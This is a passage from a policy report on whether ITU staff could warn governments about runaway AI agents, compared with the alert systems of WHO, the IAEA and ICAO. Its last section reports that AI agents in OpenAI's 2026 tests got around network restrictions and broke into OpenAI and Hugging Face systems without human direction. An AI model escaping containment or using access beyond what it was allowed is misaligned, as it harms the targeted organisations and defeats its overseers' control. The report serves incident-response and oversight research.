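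The statement was a warning rather than a notice, since the three officials judged the danger and advised governments what to do, but it was not an urgent alert. IALA's *ITU ICAO IMO Joint Statement* (2025), a bulletin for the people who run lighthouses and other aids to navigation, dates the statement to 18 March, a week before the press release.

The three officials took little risk, because they were asking governments to do what they had already agreed to do. Article 45 of the ITU Constitution requires all radio stations to operate without causing harmful interference to other countries' services. When the IMO published the statement, it recalled that a committee of its member states had already urged governments to minimise interference coming from their territory. Mario Maniewicz, the director of the Radiocommunication Bureau, could say without controversy that protection from interference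 was "at the core of ITU's mandate". An official who warned about a runaway AI agent would have no comparable rule to cite.

They also named no country. The Radio Regulations Board went further on 21 March and urged specific administrations to investigate and stop interference affecting their neighbours, but the ITU's news article did not name those administrations. Staff seem willing to warn everyone about a danger, but they leave it to a body with independent powers to tell a particular government to stop.

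### What the treaty promises officials

On paper, ITU officials may not take instructions from governments, and No. 151 of the ITU Constitution requires member states and Sector Members to "refrain from trying to influence them in the performance of their work". Companies that have joined the ITU as Sector Members therefore have the same obligation as governments. An AI developer outside the ITU does not, so it could lobby staff freely.

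No. 152 forbids officials and staff from having a financial interest in "any enterprise concerned with telecommunications". The drafters were thinking of telephone companies, and it is debatable whether the phrase covers a company that sells AI models over the Internet. The ITU would do well to settle the question before a staff member who owns shares in an AI company has to draft a warning about that company.

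Under No. 153, the weakest promise, a member state whose national is Secretary-General, deputy or Bureau director must refrain "as far as possible" from recalling that person between two Plenipotentiary Conferences. This wording leaves governments some room to recall officials anyway. It is unclear what would happen if the official refused to leave, because the rules on vacancies are in the Convention.

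None of these provisions includes a penalty. A minister who called the ITU to complain about a draft warning would breach No. 151, but few officials would want to report the call.

Officials can also be reluctant for reasons of their own. Touré told the Council in 2013 that the ITU was a neutral forum and "not the place where battles are fought", and that the secretariat's role was to implement the members' decisions. When McCullagh asked about the hearing in Congress, Conneally replied that the secretariat had no authority to interpret comments by a member state. Yet six days earlier his colleague had told Reuters that some nation state was probably using a dangerous program to spy on others. Staff at such an organisation learn to avoid offending any member, which is usually what their job requires.

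The members have also given cautious staff a written reason to stay silent. ITU's *Resolution 130 (Rev. Busan, 2014)* (2014) directs the organisation to focus on the technical and development sides of cybersecurity and excludes areas related to how member states apply legal or policy principles on national defence, national security, content and cybercrime. Later conferences may have changed the wording. The ITU could still describe how an AI agent breaks into a telephone exchange and how to keep it out, because the resolution expressly preserves technical work on reducing vulnerabilities. But if the agent's developer had a contract with a defence ministry, that ministry could call the incident a matter of national security, and a cautious ITU official could agree.

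### Elections

Elected ITU officials depend on governments for their jobs. Under Nos. 26 and 62, member states nominate candidates from among their own nationals, and then all the member states vote. An official who has annoyed twenty governments may still win re-election with the votes of the rest, but their own government can block their candidacy by not nominating them.

Bogdan-Martin no longer needs a nomination for re-election, because she has won a second term and officials may hold the same post for only two. Delegates re-elected her on 12 November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes, as Pham (2026) reported in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. According to Telecompaper, she had no challenger and the United States sponsored her candidacy. Neenan (2026), in *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU*, called her "the U.S.'s preferred candidate". She may want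 another international post after the ITU, for which American support would help, but that gives Washington much less influence over her than her need for a nomination did.

Touré also no longer faced an election when he asked Kaspersky Lab to look into the Iranian attacks. He told the Council in June 2013 that he was in his seventh year as Secretary-General, so he was in his second term in May 2012. One case can't prove that officials become bolder when they no longer face an election, but it would not be surprising if they did.

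Seizo Onoe, the Japanese director of the Standardization Bureau, has also won his second and last term. The other three officials elected in Doha can stand again in 2030, if France, Estonia and Bahrain nominate them. An alert system that relied on a Bureau director's signature might therefore work less well in the director's first term than in the second.

### Money and expertise

Under No. 160 of the ITU Constitution, each government chooses how much it pays the ITU by picking a class of contribution, measured in units. A government could put strong pressure on a secretariat it finds inconvenient by paying less, but the Constitution makes it slow to reduce a contribution.

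A state normally chooses its contribution at a Plenipotentiary Conference, and the new amount applies from the first two-year budget after it. The deadline in Doha was 23 November 2026 at the latest. A government angered by a warning sent on 7 December would have to wait for the conference of late 2030 to reduce its contribution, and on the present budget cycle the reduction would begin in 2032. Under No. 165, a state paying three or more units cannot cut its contribution by more than 15 per cent at a time, apart from some rounding, and a smaller contributor can drop by only one class. The conference, or the Council between conferences, can make exceptions for emergencies such as natural disasters.

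States may increase their payments at any time. Russia announced a rise from 10 to 15 units in 2011, the year before the Flame warning, according to ITU's *Council 2011 Highlights* (2011). There is no evidence that the money affected the warning, though people who already believed that the ITU favoured Russia could cite the increase as support. Under the 15 per cent rule, Russia could later have withdrawn only about two of its 15 units at one conference.

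An angry government has quicker options. It could break the rules and stop paying, though it would eventually lose its vote because of the arrears. It could also withdraw its voluntary funding, to which the 15 per cent limit does not apply. In 2013 Touré asked councillors to contribute to a fund that helps developing countries take part in standards work, because the ITU would otherwise find it hard to carry out the tasks members had given it.

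Dependence on outside experts is a more immediate restraint. The ITU needed Kaspersky Lab to tell it what was on the Iranian computers. According to the Brookings profile, Kaspersky then offered Touré some of his best researchers for future investigations. Resolution 130 later instructed the Development Bureau's director to seek extra resources, "in cash and in kind", for cybersecurity projects through partnerships. This is a sensible way to supplement a small budget, but it lets an outsider decide what staff can investigate.

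This would matter more with AI, because the people best placed to analyse a misbehaving AI agent work for the company that built it, for its competitors, or for government institutes in a few countries. ITU staff who relied on the developer might hear only what it wanted to disclose. If they relied on a rival, opponents would dismiss the warning as they dismissed Kaspersky's. Analyses from two unrelated laboratories in different countries would be much harder to attack, and by 2013 the ITU had agreements with both Symantec and Kaspersky Lab. But a second analysis might take days.

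### What researchers have measured

Political scientists have tried to measure how much independence governments give international organisations. *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe and Marks, 2016) describes 34 items that researchers score for each organisation and year from its treaties and other rules. Most items are about pooling, where states give up their individual vetoes and decide together, or delegation, where they leave decisions to a body such as a secretariat. *International authority* (Marks) lists the ITU among the organisations covered from 1950 to 2019.

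Whatever the ITU's scores are, they would be a poor guide to how its staff behave in an emergency. The Constitution gave Obiso no formal power to issue warnings in 2012, and a scheme that codes written rules would not capture what he did.

*The International Authority Database*, a separate dataset, supports the view that secretariats have little independence. It finds that states remain largely in control of most international organisations, and that powers to monitor and enforce are weak compared with the other functions it covers. Watching for AI incidents would be a kind of monitoring, so governments may be slow to give that job to staff.

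*Means of bureaucratic influence* (Bauer et al., 2024) compares the formal and informal sources of influence of nine international secretariats, on the theory that a secretariat can have one kind without much of the other. The ITU of 2012 fits this description fairly well. Its staff had no clear authority to warn anyone, but they had contacts in 142 countries and a Secretary-General who could get a leading security company to investigate.

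### Would staff warn about an American or Chinese system?

Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so an ITU that avoided offending either country would have little to say about the most capable systems. The runaway agent in the invented case could have come from either country.

Warning governments about an American AI agent would be awkward for Bogdan-Martin. Before Doha, her own government proposed to prohibit the ITU from supporting AI governance, and it would see such a warning as proof that the ITU had ignored its objections. The company would complain, and members of Congress might hold another hearing. But she has won her last election, the United States cannot lawfully reduce its contribution for years, and it would be hard to accuse an American nominee of serving Moscow or Beijing.

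If the agent were Chinese, her nationality would become the problem. Officials in Beijing could say about her what Carr said about Kaspersky, especially if the technical analysis came from an American laboratory that competed with the Chinese developer. They could also point out that the ITU had kept quiet about some earlier American incident. She would probably need a second analysis from a country outside the dispute, or confirmation from the operators whose networks the agent had entered, to be believed.

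The history suggests that staff would send something, provided the main facts were already public. Kaspersky Lab had published its discovery before Obiso spoke, and by 2025 pilots and ships' crews had been dealing with jammed signals for years. Once a developer or a national agency has named an AI agent, the ITU can repeat the name and cite the source at much lower political risk.

ITU staff are much less likely to be the first to identify an American or Chinese system as the source of an attack. They would need evidence they cannot collect themselves, and an elected official would have to accept a dispute with one of the two most powerful countries in AI. Even in the Flame case, the boldest of these warnings, Obiso spoke only of a "nation state", and it was American newspapers that named the countries.

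## What lets the staff of other agencies raise an alarm?

The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency against the wishes of the country where an outbreak began, because WHO's member states wrote that power into binding regulations in 2005. Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must pass on a government's report of a serious nuclear accident at once, but until 2011 they had no mandate to say how bad it might become. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) ran a public website for governments' warnings about dangerous airspace for less than three years, and gave it up after its members quarrelled over the contents.

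A comparison with the ITU needs to cover who may start an alert, whether the state concerned must consent, who decides, how long the process takes and what happens afterwards.

### The World Health Organization

#### SARS, before the rules

WHO staff sent global alerts before any rule clearly allowed them to. In February 2003, China reported an outbreak of pneumonia in Guangdong province. By March, hospital workers in Hanoi and Hong Kong were falling ill with a similar disease, and WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. Three days later it published a travel advisory that named the disease severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) and described the symptoms. In April it advised people to postpone non-essential travel to several places, including Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto.

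The International Health Regulations then in force gave staff little support. They dated from 1969, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and relied on governments to report cases. Staff could point only to the "all necessary action" clause in WHO's constitution, which doesn't mention alerts. Canada protested loudly about the advice on Toronto, and WHO withdrew it after a week, explaining that the outbreak there had eased. But without a rule to cite, WHO's staff were in a weak position to resist a government that wanted them to back down.

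Members then endorsed most of what the staff had done. In May 2003 the World Health Assembly, where all WHO's member states sit, asked the Director-General to take account of unofficial reports and to alert other countries when necessary, after informing the government concerned. Two years later it rewrote the Regulations. *Post-pandemic reform discussions in international health law* (2024) traces that revision to weaknesses SARS had exposed. ITU staff acted similarly when they issued the Flame warning, but the ITU's members never endorsed such alerts as WHO's members had.

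WHO's example is risky to follow, however. Because SARS had reached more than twenty countries by May 2003, few governments wanted to argue that the staff should have kept quiet. An official who raised the alarm about an AI agent that died out after two days could expect more criticism.

#### From a rumour to a notice

Governments amended the Regulations again in 2024, and the new text took effect on 19 September 2025. It applies to 182 of the 196 states that the Regulations bind, according to WHO's web page *International Health Regulations*. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Germany and Canada, had rejected the changes, several only until their parliaments could approve them. The older text, which already contained the main alert powers, still covers those states.

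Under Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, a government must notify WHO of any event on its territory that may be an international emergency, within 24 hours of assessing it. Each government must keep a contact point that WHO can reach at any hour, and WHO must keep one for governments (WHO, *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024).

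WHO staff don't have to wait for a state to notify them. Article 9 lets them use reports from other sources, which could include a newspaper, a laboratory or a doctor's email. They must assess each report by established epidemiological principles, then ask the state where the event is supposedly happening to verify it. Under Article 10, that state has 24 hours to send an initial reply and whatever public health information it has.

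The state cannot stop the process by staying silent, because WHO only has to "attempt to obtain verification" before it acts. WHO must also offer to help the government assess the risk. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states, taking the government's views into account. The word was "may" in the earlier text. "Should" still does not create a duty, but a Director-General who shares the information can now tell a minister who objects that sharing was expected under the rules.

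Under Article 11, WHO must send other governments, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a public health risk. It has to consult the affected state first but doesn't need that state's agreement.

A large exception covers information that governments have reported officially. WHO must generally keep it from other states until the Director-General declares an emergency, WHO confirms that the disease has spread internationally, or one of a few other conditions applies, such as evidence that the state can't contain the outbreak. The exception doesn't cover unofficial reports, so WHO may have more freedom to share a rumour that its staff have checked than a government's official report. The drafters presumably wanted governments to report early without fearing that their neighbours would immediately close the border.

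A government whose leading AI company had built the runaway agent would have the same fear. It might tell the ITU in confidence on the first day, but say nothing if it expected the ITU to send a circular to 193 other governments that evening.

#### Who declares an emergency

The Director-General alone decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". Articles 12, 48 and 49 set out the procedure:

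1. The Director-General forms a preliminary view and consults the state where the event is happening.
2. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee of outside experts. If they agree, the committee still advises on what countries should do.
3. The Director-General picks the committee's members from existing lists of experts. They should include at least one whom the affected state has nominated, and they can meet by video.
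4. The affected state may put its case to the committee, but may not ask for a postponement in order to do so.
5. The committee gives its views, and the Director-General makes the final determination.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus used that last power in July 2022, when he declared mpox an emergency although his committee had not reached a consensus.

A declaration requires the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, such as those on screening travellers or handling cargo. They are non-binding and expire after three months unless he extends them. The declaration also lets WHO share information that governments reported in confidence. It therefore mostly changes what WHO must or may do, and a government that ignores the advice may face only embarrassment. Since 2025 the Director-General can also declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level for communicable diseases that are spreading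 widely and threaten to overwhelm health systems.

#### January 2020

On 31 December 2019 WHO staff found an online statement by health officials in Wuhan about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. They asked China to verify it on 1 January. China replied on 3 January, missing the 24-hour deadline in the Regulations. On 5 January, five days after its staff found the statement, WHO issued what this report calls a notice, informing all its member states and publishing a short account of the outbreak.

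The Emergency Committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and Tedros did not declare an emergency until it met again on 30 January. Between the two meetings, confirmed cases rose from under 600 to more than 7,800. An independent panel that later reviewed the response concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a declaration by 22 January.

Tedros could have declared an emergency during those eight days without any member state's permission. He waited because his experts were split and the evidence was incomplete. Critics also accused him of deferring to China, which is hard to prove or disprove. Either way, an official can be as slow as a committee when a declaration is a large step and the facts are unclear.

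The committee suggested that WHO look into an intermediate level of alert. Some governments later proposed an "early action alert" for events below the emergency threshold, but the member states left it out of the 2024 amendments. WHO can still share information and give advice before declaring an emergency, but it has no formal signal between a notice that governments may overlook and a declaration that draws worldwide attention.

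Many governments also did little for weeks after the declaration. The panel criticized their inaction in February as strongly as the delay in January.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

#### A duty to pass on the news

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing. Monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), which took effect a month later. It has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's web page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

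Article 2 requires the state responsible for the facility to notify the IAEA and any states that the accident may physically affect. It must do so "forthwith" and give the nature, time and location of the accident. Under Article 4 the IAEA must then inform the treaty's parties, its own member states and other states at risk, also "forthwith". Staff can't choose whether to pass the notification on, much as the ITU's Secretary-General can't when a state suspends international telecommunication services. The IAEA and every party must keep contact points available at all times, which the ITU's rule on suspensions doesn't require.

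The 1986 treaty gives affected neighbours no way to start the notification process. Sweden could have telephoned the IAEA about the radiation, but the treaty would not have obliged staff to pass the warning on. An equivalent treaty for AI would require the country responsible for the runaway agent to report it, but would give the foreign operator that noticed the intrusions first no way to start the process.

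The duty also has a threshold. Article 2 covers accidents with a release that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. Under Article 3, states "may notify" other accidents. Read literally, Article 4 obliges the IAEA to pass on only Article 2 notifications. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the agency's report on the March 2011 disaster, records that Japan supplied its information under Article 3. The staff still kept other states informed about the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl, but they were arguably relying on custom and their other mandates rather than on the Article 4 duty.

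#### Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, and IAEA staff were in touch with Japanese regulators within hours. The first explosion came the next day. The agency posted a statement on its website about six hours later, according to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog under fire over role in Japan crisis* (2011). The website then kept crashing under the traffic, and staff posted updates on Facebook. Yukiya Amano, the Director General, first appeared before the press on 14 March and flew to Japan three days later.

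A few weeks after the accident, Brumfiel collected the main complaints in *Nuclear Agency Faces Reform Calls*. The IAEA's briefings often listed temperatures, pressures and radiation readings with little explanation. When radioactive iodine turned up in Tokyo's tap water, WHO said plainly that adults in the city faced no immediate health risk, while the IAEA repeated official Japanese statements. Olli Heinonen, a nuclear expert at Harvard, wanted the agency to give "its own independent assessment" and to seek information it lacked.

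Amano and his staff replied, with some justification, that they were doing what their mandate allowed. The IAEA's four roles in an emergency were to exchange official information, inform the public, arrange help on request and coordinate with other international organisations. According to its Fukushima report, these did not include predicting how an accident might develop or assessing its possible consequences. Amano also wanted to publish only facts that his staff had verified, and they had trouble reaching the official contact point in Japan.

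The IAEA has a severity scale from 1 to 7 for nuclear accidents, but even the rating comes from the regulator of the country concerned. Japan first rated Fukushima at 5, treating each reactor as a separate event, and raised the rating to 7 a month later. The change confused journalists and frightened the public. Something similar could happen if each government graded its own AI incidents.

Governments may have had reasons for keeping the IAEA weak. Duncan Snidal, a scholar of international relations at Oxford, told Brumfiel that countries threatened by an epidemic are eager for WHO's assessments, whereas the IAEA investigates its members for secret weapons programmes, so they hesitate to give it much authority. The ITU doesn't inspect anyone, but a government that regards its AI industry as a strategic asset might be as wary of an outside assessor as a government hiding nuclear activities.

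#### A wider role without a new treaty

Amano said during the crisis that members who wanted a real watchdog would have to create one. Within six months they had partly done so. According to the IAEA, they endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September 2011, in which they asked the staff to analyse the available information in an emergency and publish forecasts of what might happen next, based on evidence and scientific knowledge. The staff could now publicly assess a danger, which is at least half of what this report calls a warning.

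The members did this without amending the 1986 treaty. The plan didn't let the IAEA give orders, and the agency's forecasts still depend partly on what governments will share. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, thought it would be "insane" to let the agency take control in an emergency, because operators know their own plants better and governments might stop feeling responsible for safety.

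The IAEA's staff seem to have become bolder since then. After Russian troops occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine in 2022, Director General Rafael Grossi repeatedly described the danger there in public. The IAEA also stationed its own experts at the plant, so he did not have to choose between Russian and Ukrainian accounts.

### The International Civil Aviation Organization

#### A website for warnings

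On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. A few airlines had known about the danger there, but most had not. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) wrote to its member states a week later and set up a task force, which proposed a central website where anyone could look up such risks. *Actions taken to prevent the risks to civil aviation*, a paper that European states and others submitted to ICAO's 2016 assembly, records that the Council approved an interim procedure for the website in March 2015.

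The Conflict Zone Information Repository went online in early April. The rules that ICAO (2015) announced left its staff little to decide. Only authorised state officials could submit a warning, and the website would show which state had sent it. If the warning was about another country's airspace, that country could "review and approve" the text before publication.

ICAO had tried to build a system to relay warnings from states, but it let the government with the most to lose screen them. A country at war earns fees from airlines that cross its territory, and may not want to admit that it has lost control of some of its airspace. The task force also worried about lawsuits, and recommended a legal framework to protect ICAO from liability for what states submitted.

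#### How states closed it

Member states disagreed about the website from the start. The Dutch Safety Board's *Flying over conflict zones* (2019), a follow-up to its investigation of the MH17 crash, lists disputes over political sensitivities, who should verify the information, and whether a posting concerned a conflict zone.

In the summer of 2016 the Council changed the rules. Under the new rules (ICAO, 2016), a warning would appear immediately only if it came from the state where the conflict was. Another state could still post a warning about that airspace, but only if the two governments did not disagree. States kept the right to publish whatever they liked on their own websites, and ICAO would link to them.

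The fast route was now open only to the governments least likely to use it. OPSGROUP's *About SafeAirspace* warns airlines that the authorities of a country with unsafe airspace are very unlikely to issue reliable guidance. OPSGROUP, an association of airlines, pilots and other operators, is not neutral, because it runs a rival database. But the Dutch Safety Board similarly found in 2019 that states with armed conflicts on their territory, apart from Ukraine, had not restricted flights over the conflict areas.

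ICAO soon reduced the repository to a list of links to national websites, and in November 2017 it decided to drop the list too. Its reasons included a survey of airlines and the finding that they could get enough information elsewhere. OPSGROUP says the political and economic interests of individual states forced ICAO to withdraw inconvenient warnings. The two explanations are compatible. Airlines could find the warnings elsewhere partly because the Council had told governments to go back to using their own websites.

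#### What replaced it

ICAO has no authority to close a country's airspace or reroute airliners, as it stressed in a statement reproduced in 50skyshades' *ICAO clarifies international conflict zone guidance* (2015), but it can still write letters. The Dutch Safety Board recommended in 2015 that ICAO question states at war about the risks and consider writing to all members if a state was neglecting its duty. Four years later the Board found that ICAO could urge states to keep their airspace safe but was not doing so. The staff's caution, or their members' displeasure, mattered more here than any gap in the law.

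European governments have a system that works better. They pool their intelligence and assess the risk together, and if they rate it as high, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) publishes a bulletin. EASA's *Conflict Zone Alerting System* still offers these bulletins, and airlines outside Europe use them too. Most of the countries the bulletins describe are outside the EU, so they have no part in agreeing the text.

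The arrangements are still slow. In February 2019 the Dutch Safety Board warned that they suited long conflicts better than sudden escalations, when airlines had to rely on informal contacts. Eleven months later, on a night when Iran was expecting an American attack, an Iranian missile destroyed flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran. The board's *Safe flight routes* concluded that decisions to ban flights over conflict zones need to come sooner.

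### The four agencies compared

The ITU column covers the current position under its Constitution and past practice. The ICAO column describes the repository while it existed.

| | WHO | IAEA | ICAO repository, 2015–2017 | ITU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start an alert | The affected state, or WHO staff using reports from any source | The state responsible for the accident | Authorised officials of any member state | A state that suspends service; any government that asks for a relay; staff, in practice |
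| Must the state concerned consent? | No, but WHO must consult it | In effect yes, since the treaty relies on its report | Yes, for warnings from other states | No rule requires it |
| Who decides | The Director-General | Nobody: staff must pass on the report. The Director General speaks for the agency on the danger | The submitting state and the state it names | The Secretary-General for relays and probably notices; unclear for warnings |
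| How fast | 24 hours for the state to reply and 48 hours to settle a disagreement. In 2020, 5 days to a notice and 30 to a declaration | "Forthwith". In 2011, a first statement some six hours after the explosion | Immediate from 2016 for the state with the conflict; otherwise after the named state's review | "Immediately" for suspended services; no time limit for anything else |
| What follows | Non-binding recommendations; wider sharing of information | States take their own measures; since 2011 the IAEA adds analysis and forecasts | Airlines decide whether to fly | Nothing fixed in advance |

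WHO's powers are mostly in the treaty text. The Regulations let staff use unofficial reports, give the state 24 hours to reply, and leave the final decision on an emergency to the Director-General. If Canada protested today as it did in 2003, he could cite a specific article in response. The timing of a declaration and how far he follows a divided committee are matters of practice, and the Regulations can't ensure that he acts boldly on either.

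The IAEA's duty to pass on an official notification is also set out in a treaty. Its role in analysing an accident comes from the 2011 plan, and members could narrow that role again without amending the treaty. The ICAO repository rested on a Council procedure and had no treaty provision of its own. The Council created the website in March 2015, and by the summer of 2016 it had let the states concerned delay other countries' warnings.

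A treaty requires the ITU to relay notices of suspended service, but its warnings are based only on past practice, and it has less of that than WHO had by the end of April 2003. Practice can change faster than a treaty. The IAEA's staff got their wider role about six months after Fukushima, while WHO's revised Regulations took effect in 2007, four years after SARS.

WHO's staff have another advantage that the ITU could not gain by amending its treaties. Article 9 requires WHO's staff to assess reports by "established epidemiological principles", and doctors in different countries broadly agree on how to confirm a case and trace its spread. An ITU official with a report of a runaway AI agent could use well-tried methods to investigate the intrusions, but would have much less to go on in judging what the agent would do next.

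## How would the AI incidents of 2026 have passed through the ITU?

ITU staff could probably have published a notice about either of two prominent AI incidents of 2026 without asking the member states, but they would have had nothing to publish until a company or a government had told the public. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The break-in was later traced to models that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing. In December, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

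Neither OpenAI's July account of the breach nor the December announcement mentions the ITU. The last column of each table below and all statements in the text about what ITU staff could have done are therefore inferences from the ITU's rules and past practice.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into some of the systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents took each step without a person telling them to. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in the week of 13 July, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

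| Date in 2026 | What happened | What ITU rules would have allowed (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| May to mid-July | Agents escape from OpenAI's test environment and break into Hugging Face | Nothing in practice, because nobody had told the ITU |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face announces that it has stopped an AI agent | A notice repeating the company's account |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges that the models were its own | A notice naming OpenAI, with OpenAI as the source |
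| 28 July | OpenAI reports that the models also used accounts on four other services | An updated notice |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two research firms publish technical reports | A fuller notice; a warning only on a doubtful legal basis |
| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel publishes its assessment | A circular forwarding the assessment to all member states |
| 23 September | Australia's prime minister discloses that an OpenAI agent got into a government database | A relay, if Australia had asked for one |

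#### While the agents were active

The ITU's approval rules would have made no difference at this stage. The people who could have raised the alarm worked for OpenAI and Hugging Face, and it is not clear which company noticed first. OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity, but also that Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two teams made contact. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by an AI policy institute, lists who noticed first among its open questions. It also asks whether OpenAI had any internal rules on reporting such incidents to a government.

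In its July account, OpenAI said it had notified the maker of some flawed software and the owners of the accounts its models had used. It did not mention notifying a government, so there was probably no official message for the ITU to relay. The companies could still have written to the ITU directly.

An early alert might have helped other companies look for the same intruders. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI conceded on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach, so there may have been time to send an alert.

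A public alert could also have done harm. On 21 July OpenAI was still working with the software's maker to repair the flaw that had let the agents out, and a careless notice would have pointed criminals towards it. The agents also had internet access, so they might have found the alert themselves. A confidential message to national cybersecurity agencies would have been safer, but ITU staff do not usually write to them.

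#### After the announcements

Once Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, ITU staff could have sent its account to 194 governments the same day. They would first have had to decide whether the breach was a telecommunication matter, because Hugging Face is not a telephone company. The agents travelled over the internet, but OpenAI reported no damage to a public network. The breach is therefore a weaker case for a notice than the hypothetical attack on telephone operators by an AI agent.

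Staff could have cited their 2012 warning about the Flame malware, which was also not about telephone networks. A short factual notice would probably have survived a challenge. Still, the United States was about to propose that the ITU stop supporting AI governance, and it would have had a reasonable argument against a circular about two American companies.

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, did publish an entry in its incident monitor. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) has the same date as OpenAI's announcement. An AI system wrote the summary, and under its disclaimer, readers should not report the entry as the official view of the OECD or its members. The ITU could presumably do the same, but few operators would disconnect anything because of a message that the sender does not endorse as its official view, so this kind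 of disclaimer suits a database better than an alarm.

The facts also kept changing. OpenAI called its July findings preliminary and added the four other services a week later. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six more incidents on 17 September, along with plans for a disclosure framework. Four days later, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026), a reprint of a UN News report, reported that around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A government that had read only a July notice would not have known the scale. ITU staff would have needed to send corrections for two months and attribute every fact, so that they did not present OpenAI's mistakes as the ITU's own findings.

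The Australian disclosure was a better opportunity for the ITU because Australia, a member state, knew about an intrusion into its own systems and could vouch for the facts. The database held health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). If Australia had asked Doreen Bogdan-Martin to tell the other members, she could almost certainly have done so that day. The prime minister instead told a press conference in New York, which was at least as fast.

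### The UN panel's brief

The UN did produce a brief assessing the breach, and no government had to approve it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval".

The UN General Assembly established the Panel in a resolution of 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity. The Panel produces an annual report and briefs on emerging issues. The UN's digital technology office coordinates a secretariat that includes people from the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The secretariat provides logistical and other support but does not direct the science. Governments therefore consented when they created the Panel and chose its members, and they do not vote on each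 text. ITU members accepted a similar arrangement for the Radio Regulations Board.

Governments gave up little by agreeing to this. The Panel may not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. In the brief, its members list practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any. The brief would still count as a warning if the ITU had issued it, because the members assessed a danger. They found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could keep more capable agents under control. No ITU official has equally clear authority to publish such a judgement.

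The brief came out 62 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. The ITU Council needed only 25 days to convene its August session on the Doha conference, so a body that needed nobody's approval took more than twice as long to publish as 48 governments took to meet. (By the time they met, councillors could have been reading about the breach in the newspapers for a month.)

The Panel probably spent much of its time waiting for evidence. It relied on the two companies' disclosures and on an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their technical reports on 26 August, according to Forlini (2026), and the Panel finished 26 days later. It saved some time by releasing an unedited version, but it may have held the brief back for a few days, since it was published just as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly.

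This is quick for a scientific assessment, but the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems since July. ITU staff could have forwarded the brief to every member state within an hour of its release, and few governments would have complained, because experts appointed by the General Assembly would have been responsible for its contents. Ministries would have received a well-argued warning, but the danger it described would have been two months old.

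The Panel is independent of governments but was still criticised. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why its members had picked this incident first. They thought the Panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and they objected to its opaque workings. ITU staff who chose which AI incidents to publicise would face the same complaints and have less scientific standing to answer them.

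### The calls for incident reporting

Two days after the brief appeared, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, which France convened. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, told the members that AI agents had done things that would be crimes if a human did them (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

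Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the speakers proposed:

- Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also called for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new threats.
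- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a notification system for incidents "significant to global security".
- Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for stronger global standards on disclosing incidents, and suggested that companies might have to share full records of what their agents had done.

In Xinhua's account, nobody named the ITU, and none of the four proposals was linked to an organisation. A delegate may still have mentioned the ITU, since a news summary can leave out a passing remark.

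The ITU would suit some of these proposals better than others. Its study groups could write a common definition, though governments would probably insist on the slower approval procedure because the definition would determine who has to report. Its members already include governments and telephone companies, two of the groups that Altman wanted to connect. But it has no secure channel to the people who defend networks, and it could not force a company to hand over its agents' records. Amodei's threshold might exclude the breach that prompted the meeting, since an intrusion into one company's servers is not obviously a matter of global security.

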